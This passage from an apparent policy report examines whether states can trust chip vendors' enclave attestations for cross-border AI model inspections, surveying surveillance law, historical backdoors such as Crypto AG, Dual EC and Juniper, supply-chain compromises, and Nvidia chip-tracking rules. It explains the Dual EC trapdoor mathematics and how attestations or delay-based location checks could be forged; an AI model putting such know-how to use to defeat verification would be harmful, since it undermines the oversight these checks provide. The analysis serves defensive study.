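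The Chinese government reads the law more narrowly. Yang Jiechi, then China's most senior diplomat, told the Munich Security Conference in 2019 that Chinese law did not require companies to install backdoors or collect intelligence. Officials stress the words "in accordance with law" and point to article 8, which tells intelligence agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of organisations. The Foreign Ministry has also said China will never ask companies to collect data abroad in breach of local law. This promise would do little to reassure an inspector who runs a test in China, because Chinese law is the local law there.

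Lawyers disagree about how much the wording matters. In 2018 Huawei gave the US telecommunications regulator an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that no Chinese law empowered the state to make an equipment manufacturer plant a backdoor. Clifford Chance, a London firm, reviewed the opinion but noted that its review was not a legal opinion on Chinese law. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the opinion read the statutes too generously and that a Chinese company could not realistically use the courts to resist the Communist Party or the security services. Jeremy Daum, who runs a website that translates Chinese laws, argued in 2024 that foreigners had read too much into article 7 and that it does not by itself create an unlimited power. But he thought the state could still pressure Chinese companies by other means. Clarke and Daum disagree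 about the article, but both their views imply that an inspector cannot rely on the wording of the law to protect a Chinese vendor from state pressure.

China's 2021 rules on security vulnerabilities are more specific and probably more useful to a state that wants to cheat. Companies that provide hardware or software in China must report a flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, and fixing it often takes much longer. In 2023 the researchers Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how these reports reach the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. If Huawei found a flaw that let a host read an enclave's memory, the Chinese state could learn of it while every machine was still exposed, without anyone at Huawei building a backdoor or signing anything false. American and other foreign vendors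 that sell in China may have to report flaws too.

The ministry has shown that it expects prompt reports. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source program, and told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains it. Alibaba did not promptly tell the ministry, and the ministry suspended the company from an information-sharing partnership for six months.

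China's Cryptography Law, in force since 2020, gives vendors some protection. Article 31 bars cryptography regulators and "relevant departments" from demanding source code or other proprietary information from companies that make commercial encryption products. A signing key arguably counts as proprietary information. However, it is unclear whether "relevant departments" include the intelligence agencies, and an agency could argue that the National Intelligence Law gives it a separate power. The Counter-Terrorism Law explicitly requires help with decryption, but only from telecommunications and internet companies.

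### Britain's notices to Apple

The United Kingdom is home to the AI chip designer Graphcore. Under the country's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can give a company a technical capability notice if a judicial commissioner approves. The notice can require the company to keep the ability to remove encryption it has applied itself. The government still needs separate authority, such as a warrant, to obtain anyone's data.

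The law applies to telecommunications operators, a broad category that includes foreign companies with British users. A chip designer that offers no communications service would have grounds to object, and no published case has tested whether a notice could bind such a company. If it could, the minister might require the designer to keep copies of the secrets in its chips, which would give the state control over how the designer makes keys.

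Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection for British users in February 2025 after receiving such a notice. This optional setting keeps the keys to a customer's online files on the customer's own devices, where Apple can't use them. Apple appears to have complied with the notice by withdrawing the setting (Martin 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but the *Financial Times* reported a new order in September.

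Apple brought a second legal claim in July 2026, after changed circumstances ended its first. The government did not want to confirm that any notice existed. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), heard parts of the dispute without Apple, and parts without the campaign groups that had brought a parallel claim. On 19 November 2026 they ruled that confirming the notice would not damage national security, and stated publicly that the government had given Apple one. *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes their remark that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew.

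The judges have not yet considered whether Britain's technical capability notice to Apple is lawful, and the parties expect a hearing in the first half of 2027. The notice's contents remain secret. In late November, customers outside Britain could still turn on the setting, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

Apple was legally required to stay silent about the notice for almost two years, although newspapers reported it within weeks. The requirement also applied in the United States, Apple's home country. Carmichael and colleagues quote a letter from two members of the US Congress, who wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the Vice President and the Attorney General but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress. A state that worries about Intel's home government should therefore also consider other governments that can threaten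 Intel's sales, including China.

Apple could satisfy Britain by withdrawing a feature because the change was visible and its customers could react. If an enclave vendor withdrew a feature, the inspectors would be warned and could stop the tests. A government that wanted to deceive the inspectors would have to order the vendor to keep the feature and secretly weaken it.

### An American court on suppliers' influence

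Governments also worry about vendors' power over their own products. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use the company's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, declared the use of Claude a supply-chain risk and excluded Claude from the department's systems. One of the department's reasons was that Anthropic could "alter system guardrails and model weights".

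On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion, two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Anthropic had told the court that Claude had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". It also decided that Anthropic's good intentions were irrelevant, because the legal definition of a supply-chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

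A Chinese official could apply this reasoning to Intel with few changes. Even if Intel has no backdoor and no wish to cheat, it writes every firmware update for its chips, and China could not safely refuse them all. If the Pentagon may reject an American supplier for having this kind of influence, China can reasonably worry about a supplier under a rival's laws.

The ruling does not show that suppliers with such influence are likely to misuse it. The court deferred heavily to the department's judgment on national security and was interpreting a statute about what the government may buy. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that the statute covered only deliberate, deceptive subversion. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, agrees with her in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In August, a federal judge in California had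 ruled that a parallel designation under a narrower law was unconstitutional retaliation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

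The dispute also shows that a government can put heavy pressure on a company without ordering it to do anything. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. A chip vendor that received a quiet request from an intelligence agency would have to consider its government contracts and export licences before refusing. Intel has another reason to cooperate because the US government acquired about a tenth of the company in 2025.

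### Lawful, contested and covert

| Order to a chip vendor | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over data | Lawful for vendors' cloud services; doubtful for a firm that only sells chips | Broad legal duty, with no public test of its limits | Lawful for telecommunications operators; untested for chip designers |
| Hand over a key | Contested: a court ordered it in 2013, but the appeal left its legality open | Same broad duty, though the Cryptography Law may limit it | A notice can require access to encrypted data; the Apple case is pending |
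| Sign something | Contested: two magistrates disagreed in 2016 | Same broad duty; no law mentions it explicitly | Untested |
| Stay silent | Lawful, and the vendor can challenge the order | Lawful | Lawful, but a tribunal rejected total secrecy in 2026 |

The table shows that American vendors have an advantage because they can challenge an order and sometimes do so in public. But Chinese evaluators would learn only about the challenges that became public. If Intel lost in the surveillance court or never objected, the evaluators would hear nothing, just as they would if the government had never asked.

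A state might also bypass the company and avoid the legal question. An intelligence agency could recruit one of the few employees who operate the certificate system, or break into that system and copy a key. Intel's lawyers would then have no order to challenge, and its executives could truthfully deny having helped. A vendor might also cooperate voluntarily or for payment, as the cases in the next section show. A law forbidding the US government to compel false signatures would therefore still leave China exposed, although it would make it easier for Intel's staff to refuse or report an order.

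## What states have done to commercial cryptography and hardware

Intelligence agencies have bought technology companies, paid them, broken into them, and tampered with their products during shipping to customers. In the longest-running case on record, two agencies owned a Swiss company that more than 120 countries trusted to keep their messages secret.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG sold machines that governments used to encrypt diplomatic and military messages. On 12 June 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, became its secret owners, with half the shares each. A law firm in Liechtenstein registered the shares and hid the owners' names. The BND sold its half in 1993, and the CIA dissolved the company in 2018, according to Nehring (2020), in *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?*

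The cooperation began before the purchase. The company's founder, Boris Hagelin, was a friend of the American codebreaker William Friedman. Dover and Aldrich's *Cryptography and the Global South* dates their "Gentleman's Agreement" to a 1951 dinner in Washington, where Hagelin agreed to sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved. But according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, which draws on internal CIA and BND documents, American officials rejected Friedman's proposals in 1950 and 1951, though Hagelin behaved as if they had accepted, and nobody ever put the deal in writing. By 1967 the NSA was designing the inner workings of a new Crypto AG machine.

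The machines used weaker ciphers than the buyers expected, sometimes with shorter keys, and the agencies still had to intercept each message and break it by computer. Dover and Aldrich reject early press reports that the machines secretly transmitted their keys. The company made a secure version for a few favoured countries and a "readable" one for everyone else. According to Crypto Museum, by the end of the 1970s the NSA could read 96% of the traffic it intercepted from the electronic machines it had influenced, compared with about 7% from new machines made by Gretag, a Swiss competitor.

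Several customers noticed that something was wrong. Italy and Egypt found a weakness in one model by 1976, and the company gave each customer a new cipher that was stronger but still readable. In June 1979 Argentina's navy found a flaw in another model and summoned the chief executive to Buenos Aires. He offered a repair that the NSA had already designed, and the Argentines accepted it. They complained again after the Falklands War in 1982. The company's mathematician, who was working with the agencies, blamed an old voice scrambler, and Argentina kept buying. Each repair blocked the attack the customer had found but still let the NSA read the messages.

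Only a few people inside the company knew the truth, and engineers who did not know kept making the machines secure. Peter Frutiger, the head of research, replaced a rigged cipher in the Syrian army's equipment, and the chief executive dismissed him in March 1977. (Frutiger said in 2020 that he had known about the agencies and had left by choice.) Another engineer, Mengia Caflisch, broke one of the NSA's ciphers soon after she arrived and designed a machine that the NSA could not read. The company had built 50 before the NSA could intervene. Any engineer who maintains a rigged cipher may notice the flaw, so a false vendor certificate, which nobody has to maintain, should be easier to keep secret.

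Swiss federal police investigated Crypto AG twice without settling whether it sold weakened cipher machines. According to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the parliamentary committee that oversees the Swiss intelligence services, a former head of research told the police in 1977 that the company was weakening its exports on foreign orders. Army signals experts advised the police to obtain a suspect machine from abroad, which took until 1982. After examining it for a year, the experts could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although its circuits did not match the user manual. The police investigated again in 1994 but could not find out who owned the company. Swiss foreign intelligence had known since autumn 1993, but it told the police that it had no sign of foreign agencies behind the company. It also collected details of the weak ciphers so that it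 could break them too.

Crypto AG was based in neutral Switzerland, but one side in the Cold War owned it, so rival states may not be able to trust a vendor just because it comes from a neutral country. The Swiss committee concluded that its government could not responsibly buy encryption from foreign suppliers, because the government could check or influence a design only if the supplier developed and built the equipment in Switzerland.

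The evidence for all this is unusually good. The committee obtained the CIA's internal history and had no doubt that it was authentic, although it found errors in the details about Switzerland. Dover and Aldrich add that the BND wrote its own account partly to correct the CIA's, and that the two agree on the essentials. But the case is weak evidence of whether an agency could fool a determined rival, because China and the Soviet Union never bought the machines, and most of the customers that did had far fewer codebreakers than the NSA.

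### A trapdoor in a public standard

Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, is a random number generator that the NSA designed and the US standards agency, NIST, adopted in 2006. Encryption keys come from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

The generator keeps a secret number *s*, called its state, and uses two public points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. Multiplying such a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible. At each step, the generator multiplies *Q* by *s* and outputs most of the first coordinate of the result. It also multiplies *P* by *s* and uses the first coordinate of that result as its next state.

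Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. This person sees an output, reconstructs the point *sQ* and multiplies it by *d*:

*d* × *sQ* = *s* × *dQ* = *sP*

The first coordinate of *sP* is the next state, which determines every later output. The generator holds back 2 of the 32 bytes in each coordinate, so the attacker has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly. As far as is publicly known, nobody can do this without *d*. Examining *P* and *Q* alone doesn't reveal whether someone has *d*.

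The researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out the possible trapdoor in 2007. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* shows from patent filings that the NSA had heard about it by 2005, before NIST published the standard. There was also little technical reason to want the generator, which was much slower than the alternatives and produced less random output, as Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen note in *Dual EC*. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported, from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had put a back door in the standard. NIST then "strongly" advised against using it, as Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013) recounts. The case against the NSA is strong, but nobody outside the agency has shown that it possesses *d*.

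A trapdoor would be useful only if companies used the generator. Menn (2013) reported in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* that the security company RSA received $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in BSafe, a toolkit that other companies built into their products. His two sources were familiar with the contract. The sum was more than a third of the relevant division's revenue for the previous year. Several current and former employees told him that government officials had misled RSA by presenting the generator as an advance in security.

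RSA "categorically" denied entering into a secret contract to adopt a generator it knew to be flawed. Its statement, quoted in Schneier's *NSA Spying*, said it had chosen Dual EC in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, called this an "artfully worded quasi-denial". RSA could have taken the money without knowing about the flaw. Intel or Nvidia could likewise adopt a weak component in good faith because a government agency recommended it.

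### A second attacker changes the lock

Juniper Networks, an American company, added Dual EC to its NetScreen firewalls in 2008. Businesses and governments used these firewalls to encrypt links between offices. Juniper chose its own *Q*, and said in 2013 that a second generator scrambled Dual EC's output before anyone could see it.

Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, took apart dozens of versions of the firmware and found that the second generator never ran because two parts of the program shared a counter. The first part set the counter so high that the second ended immediately. The firewall sends a random value unencrypted at the start of each connection, and the same release lengthened that value from 20 bytes to 32. The attack needs at least 26. They put their own *Q* into a real firewall and decrypted a connection after observing no other traffic.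 They could not tell whether anyone knew the *d* that matched Juniper's original *Q*.

In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firmware. Intruders had already made the same change, replacing Juniper's *Q* with another, and could presumably read the traffic of any customer who installed the altered version. Juniper told members of Congress in 2020 that a national government was responsible. Bloomberg reported the following year that the intruders belonged to a Chinese hacking group, and that Juniper had adopted Dual EC because the Pentagon wanted it.

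If both accounts are right, China took over a US-designed mechanism by changing one number. The American laboratory in the running example should therefore worry about a secret American backdoor in Intel's chips as much as the Chinese evaluators do, because a third state might find the backdoor and use it to steal the weights.

### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the US government openly proposed the Clipper chip, an NSA design that would encrypt phone calls and let the authorities decrypt them. Each chip had its own secret key. Two government agencies would each hold half of that key and release their halves when investigators had legal authority to listen. Each call would carry a data field that identified the chip and contained the call's encryption key in a form that only the chip's key could unlock.

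In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could forge a field that the receiving chip would accept. This flaw mainly let users keep the encryption while shutting the government out, although the Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes it as one that let unauthorised people in. Only one commercial phone ever contained the chip.

Intel's stored provisioning secrets and AMD's seeds give those companies similar power over individual chips. The Clipper plan at least had public rules for using the keys and divided the keys between two agencies, although both agencies belonged to the same government.

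### Tampering on the way to the customer

In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA newsletter from 2010 that described how agency staff diverted shipments of routers and servers, installed hidden surveillance devices or software, repacked the boxes and sent them on. A photograph showed staff opening a box with Cisco's logo. One altered device, bound for Syria's state telecommunications company, connected to the NSA several months later. Nothing in the published documents suggests that Cisco knew. Its chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company began sending some equipment to decoy addresses.

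Between 1976 and 1984 the Soviet Union bugged 16 IBM electric typewriters in the American embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad, probably while the machines were in transit. A hollowed-out metal bar inside each typewriter held electronics that detected each keystroke and sent the text out by radio. Routine searches missed the bugs for eight years. The NSA found them only after an ally warned that its own equipment had been bugged, which led the agency to fly tonnes of machines home and X-ray them.

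Attestation should catch altered firmware, but it would not reveal an extra component on the circuit board that reads the signals on the chip's connections. American inspectors who shipped GPUs to China for a test, or Chinese inspectors who bought a server from an American dealer, would therefore need to guard the equipment from the factory to the test room.

### Secrets stolen from the maker

In February 2015 The Intercept published documents from 2010 in which GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, described breaking into Gemalto, a Dutch-based company and the world's largest maker of SIM cards, with the NSA's help. The manufacturer puts a secret key on each card and sends a copy to the phone company, which uses it to recognise the card and encrypt calls. The agencies read the email of employees who handled the key files and collected keys in bulk. With a phone's key, they could decrypt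 its recorded calls without breaking the cipher or asking the phone company for help.

Gemalto checked its records and confirmed that it had suffered sophisticated attacks in 2010 and 2011. It thought the agencies were probably responsible, but said they could not have stolen keys on a massive scale because it had by then introduced a secure transfer system for most customers. It also said it had never supplied the Somali phone company from which GCHQ claimed to have taken 300,000 keys. There is therefore good evidence of the break-in but not of how many keys were stolen.

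RSA suffered a comparable theft in March 2011. Its SecurID tokens are small devices that display a new login code every minute, computed from a secret seed. RSA kept copies of the seeds, and intruders stole information that helped them imitate tokens. Attackers soon used the stolen information against the defence company Lockheed Martin, and RSA offered many customers replacement tokens. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told a Senate committee in 2012 that China was behind the theft.

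The Gemalto and SecurID thefts are the nearest parallels to an agency copying provisioning secrets from Intel or seeds from AMD. AMD's hardware security modules should make copying harder than it was at Gemalto, where employees sent keys by email. But the SecurID theft shows that a company can lose its customers' secrets to a foreign state even when its home government wants them protected.

### Valid signatures on malicious software

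In 2018 attackers placed a malicious version of an update program on the servers of the Taiwanese computer maker ASUS. The program had a genuine ASUS signature, and hundreds of thousands of computers installed it. It checked each computer's network address and downloaded more malicious code only on about 600 computers the attackers had chosen. The Russian security company Kaspersky found it in January 2019, and researchers linked it to a Chinese hacking group. Firmware that interferes only with an agreed test program would work on the same principle.

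Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds, an American software company, in 2019. It inserted code while the company's systems were turning source code into a finished program, so the company signed the result without noticing. About 18,000 customers downloaded it, and the intruders then broke into nine US government agencies and around 100 companies. The American security company FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own systems. Russia denied involvement. Rebuilding the program from clean source code would have exposed the change.

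An operation against Microsoft in 2023 came closest to forging an attestation. A Chinese group obtained a key Microsoft used to sign login tokens, which its servers accept as proof that a user has already verified their identity. The group forged tokens, which the servers accepted because the signatures were valid, and read the email of senior American officials, including the Commerce Secretary. A US government review board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how the group had got the key.

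The State Department caught the intruders because it had bought detailed activity logs and noticed unusual access to its mailboxes. An inspector who received a forged attestation would have no such record, because the host keeps the server's logs.

Those operations mostly aimed to read secrets, but Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, also falsified results. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant while showing the plant's operators normal readings it had recorded earlier. Some of its components carried valid signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged it.

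### Disputed accusations

In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese military agents had added tiny chips to server motherboards made for Supermicro, an American company that used factories in China. It cited 17 unnamed sources and said the chips had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. An outside firm hired by Supermicro examined a sample of boards and found no such chips.

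Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer one in February 2021, reporting that American agencies had been investigating tampered Supermicro equipment for about a decade. Supermicro called the new allegations inaccurate too. Engineers agree that such an implant is possible, and a security researcher demonstrated a crude version on a Cisco firewall in 2019. But thousands of Supermicro's customers have had years to look for the chips, and nobody has publicly produced one. The reports should count for little until somebody does.

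The claims about Huawei are more varied, and matter more here because Huawei would be a likely vendor for Chinese enclaves. Bloomberg reported in December 2021 that a Huawei software update had infected an Australian phone network in 2012, copied its traffic to China for a few days and then deleted itself. Former officials told Bloomberg that Chinese intelligence had placed agents among the technicians who maintained the network. Huawei denied the allegations, and no government has published the code. In 2020 American officials said that Huawei could secretly reach phone networks through the interfaces meant for police wiretaps, but they released no technical evidence.

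Britain had the best opportunity to check Huawei's products for backdoors. Security-cleared staff at a centre that Huawei paid for examined the company's source code for years under the supervision of British intelligence. The centre's oversight board reported in 2019 that poor engineering at Huawei had left serious flaws, but that British officials did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. The centre also had great trouble confirming that the software in British networks matched the source code it had read, so its failure to find a backdoor is only moderate evidence that none existed.

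The best documented operation involving Huawei was carried out by the United States. The *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported in 2014, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA had hacked into Huawei's headquarters, partly in the hope of spying through equipment that Huawei sold to other countries. A state that trusts China enough to accept Huawei chips would still have to consider whether the United States had compromised them.

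Russia faces a similar accusation over Kaspersky. In 2017 American newspapers reported that Russian intelligence had used the company's antivirus software to search customers' computers for secret American files, and that Israeli spies inside Kaspersky's network had watched it happen. Kaspersky denied helping any government. It said its software had copied some NSA files because it correctly recognised them as hacking tools, and that the company had then deleted them. Neither side has published enough evidence for an outsider to decide which account is true.

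### How long operations stayed hidden

| Case | Main evidence | Did the vendor know? | Time hidden | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | CIA and BND internal histories | A few people did | About 50 years for the ownership, with rumours from the 1980s | Journalists obtained the histories |
| Dual EC and RSA | Leaked documents; unnamed sources for the payment | RSA denies knowing of the flaw | About nine years for the payment | Snowden's leak, then Reuters |
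| Juniper's altered *Q* | The firmware itself | No sign that it did | About three years | Juniper reviewed its code |
| Clipper chip | Public proposal | Yes | Never hidden | The government announced it |
| Cisco shipments | Leaked NSA newsletter | No sign that it did | At least three years | Snowden's leak |
| IBM typewriters | The bugs | No | Eight years | An ally's warning, then X-rays |
| Gemalto | Leaked GCHQ documents; company records | No | About five years | Snowden's leak |
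| SecurID seeds | RSA's announcement | No | Weeks at most | RSA noticed the intruders |
| ASUS updates | The signed files | No | About seven months | Kaspersky |
| SolarWinds updates | The signed files | No | More than a year | FireEye |
| Microsoft's signing key | Government review | No | About a month for the email theft | A customer's logs |
| Supermicro (disputed) | Unnamed sources | Denies it happened | Unknown | Bloomberg |
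| Huawei in Australia (disputed) | Former officials | Denies it happened | Nine years, if true | Bloomberg |
| Kaspersky (disputed) | Unnamed officials | Denies helping | About two years, if true | Reportedly, Israeli spies |

The table can include only operations that somebody exposed, so it may understate how long successful operations last. It also leans towards American cases, because Snowden leaked the NSA's files and nobody has leaked a comparable collection from China or Russia.

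Customers rarely uncovered a hidden weakness by examining the product. Argentina and Egypt found flaws in their cipher machines but accepted repairs from Crypto AG, the company that had rigged them. Dual EC was an exception because its design was public, and outside researchers identified the possible trapdoor about a year after NIST adopted it. An enclave's firmware is closed, which makes it more like Crypto AG's machines than like Dual EC.

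No state is publicly known to have gotten a chip vendor to forge an enclave's attestation. Researchers such as Shen and Qin have forged attestations, but without the vendor's help. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because states have not yet relied on enclaves to check each other's AI models and so have not had this reason to cheat. A victim also might not have noticed a forgery.

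## The dispute over backdoors and tracking in Nvidia chips

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor risks in the H20, a slowed-down AI chip that Nvidia had designed for sale in China under American export rules. The regulator gave no technical evidence. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

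### From the bill to the summons

The lawmakers' plans were public. In May 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former particle physicist, wanted regulators to require a way to track chips after sale and a way to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced that month, covered only tracking. Foster and seven colleagues introduced the House version on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). In July the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the government to explore "new and existing location verification features" on AI chips. The Chinese summons followed about a week later.

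Nvidia denied the accusation the same day. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer reply in English and Chinese, titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that hackers could exploit any built-in control, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He accepted tools like those that find or wipe a lost phone, because the owner chooses to use them.

A week later, Reuters reported that American authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI chips that they thought smugglers might divert to China. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) names Dell, Super Micro, Nvidia and AMD as makers of the shipped equipment. The trackers were in the shipments, not in the chips themselves, so they are not evidence of a backdoor. But they did show Chinese officials that the US government was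 already secretly tracking some of this hardware.

### What China has done about purchases

Chinese state media repeated the accusation in August, and *Bloomberg* reported that officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. By November, Beijing had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, according to press reports.

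The next dispute was over the H200, a much faster chip that President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell to China. Press reports in January 2026 said that Chinese customs officials were turning H200s away and, about two weeks later, that Beijing had approved a first batch. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) judged in February that the American decision to sell H200s did not seem to be changing China's push to build its own chips (the subject of the next section).

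By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s in China, although Washington still allowed such sales case by case. Nvidia made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in its latest quarter, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), but it has told investors not to expect any revenue from China.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The Commerce Department would have one year after the Act became law to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad, so that officials could tell whether someone had illegally diverted them (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The original bill allowed 180 days.

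The mechanism need not be in the chip. The definition includes periodic audits at the customer's site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations (written assurances, not signed reports from a chip) and location signals as other options. The department would decide which to require. Companies would also have to tell the department when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was where it should be, or when there was evidence that someone had tried to disable or spoof the mechanism.

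The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group that supports the bill, claims in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. But the clause it quotes only prevents the bill from being read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The clause limits what the Commerce Department could demand under the bill, but Nvidia could still add a kill switch voluntarily, and Congress could require one in a later law.

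The department would also have two years to study stronger mechanisms, and up to two more to require them, so Chinese officials can't tell from the Act alone what an American chip will contain in 2030.

The Act is close to becoming law. House and Senate leaders agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than 50 years. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this "a significant endorsement". As of 4 December, the leaders had not released the final text, so the wording could still change.

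### How a delay-based location check works

The method that has attracted the most attention relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. Suppose an Nvidia customer has a licence to use a GPU in Malaysia, and there is a trusted server, called a landmark, at a known address in Kuala Lumpur. As in an attestation, the landmark sends the GPU a fresh random number and checks the signature on the reply, but it also measures how long the reply takes.

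If the round trip takes time *t* and light travels at speed *c*, the distance *d* between the landmark and the GPU can't be more than half of what light could cover in that time:

*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the GPU is at most 1,500 km from Kuala Lumpur. It can't be in mainland China, which is about 2,000 km away at its nearest point. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, which lowers the practical limit to about 1,000 km, and the GPU is probably closer still because cables don't run straight and equipment takes time to respond.

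A smuggler can make a chip look further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer. A slow reply doesn't prove smuggling, because a busy network would also cause one. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund gives a precision of about 50 miles (80 km). For that, the reply would have to come back in about 0.8 milliseconds over fibre, which would require a landmark near each large data centre.

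Landmarks are cheap by the standards of the chip industry. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, estimated that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s using ordinary rented cloud servers as landmarks. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* rates the method as less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake.

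In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed one of three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology who had compared ways to track chips. The three concluded that only timed signals and in-person inspections were accurate and secure enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. But the researchers thought timed signals had serious limitations, and recommended supplementing them with inspections.

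Like attestation, the method fails if anyone, including Nvidia, has a copy of the GPU's key. An ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur could then answer promptly for the GPU while the GPU ran in Shenzhen.

A location check would not break an enclave by itself, because it reveals roughly where a GPU is and that it is switched on but does not read the GPU's memory. If the firmware did only what Nvidia said it did, Chinese evaluators who sent their questions to a server with such a check would be no more exposed than if they used one without it.

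### Nvidia's monitoring software and Foster's account

Nvidia announced its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. It lets customers monitor the performance of their chips across several data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs would have to use the software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) explains that the software verifies the identity and location of chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. Stanciuc also cites a *Bloomberg* report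 that the new policy departs from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

The announcement weakened a distinction that Nvidia had relied on in 2025, when it wrote that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". Fleet Intelligence is still software, and the cloud companies know about it. But they can no longer refuse it without losing their good standing with Nvidia, and its records contribute to an American government audit.

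Foster told *MIT Technology Review*, in an article published on 12 November, that Nvidia's representatives had privately accepted that the company could meet the Act's location requirements. "They never put anything in writing," he said, but their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, had called the Act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

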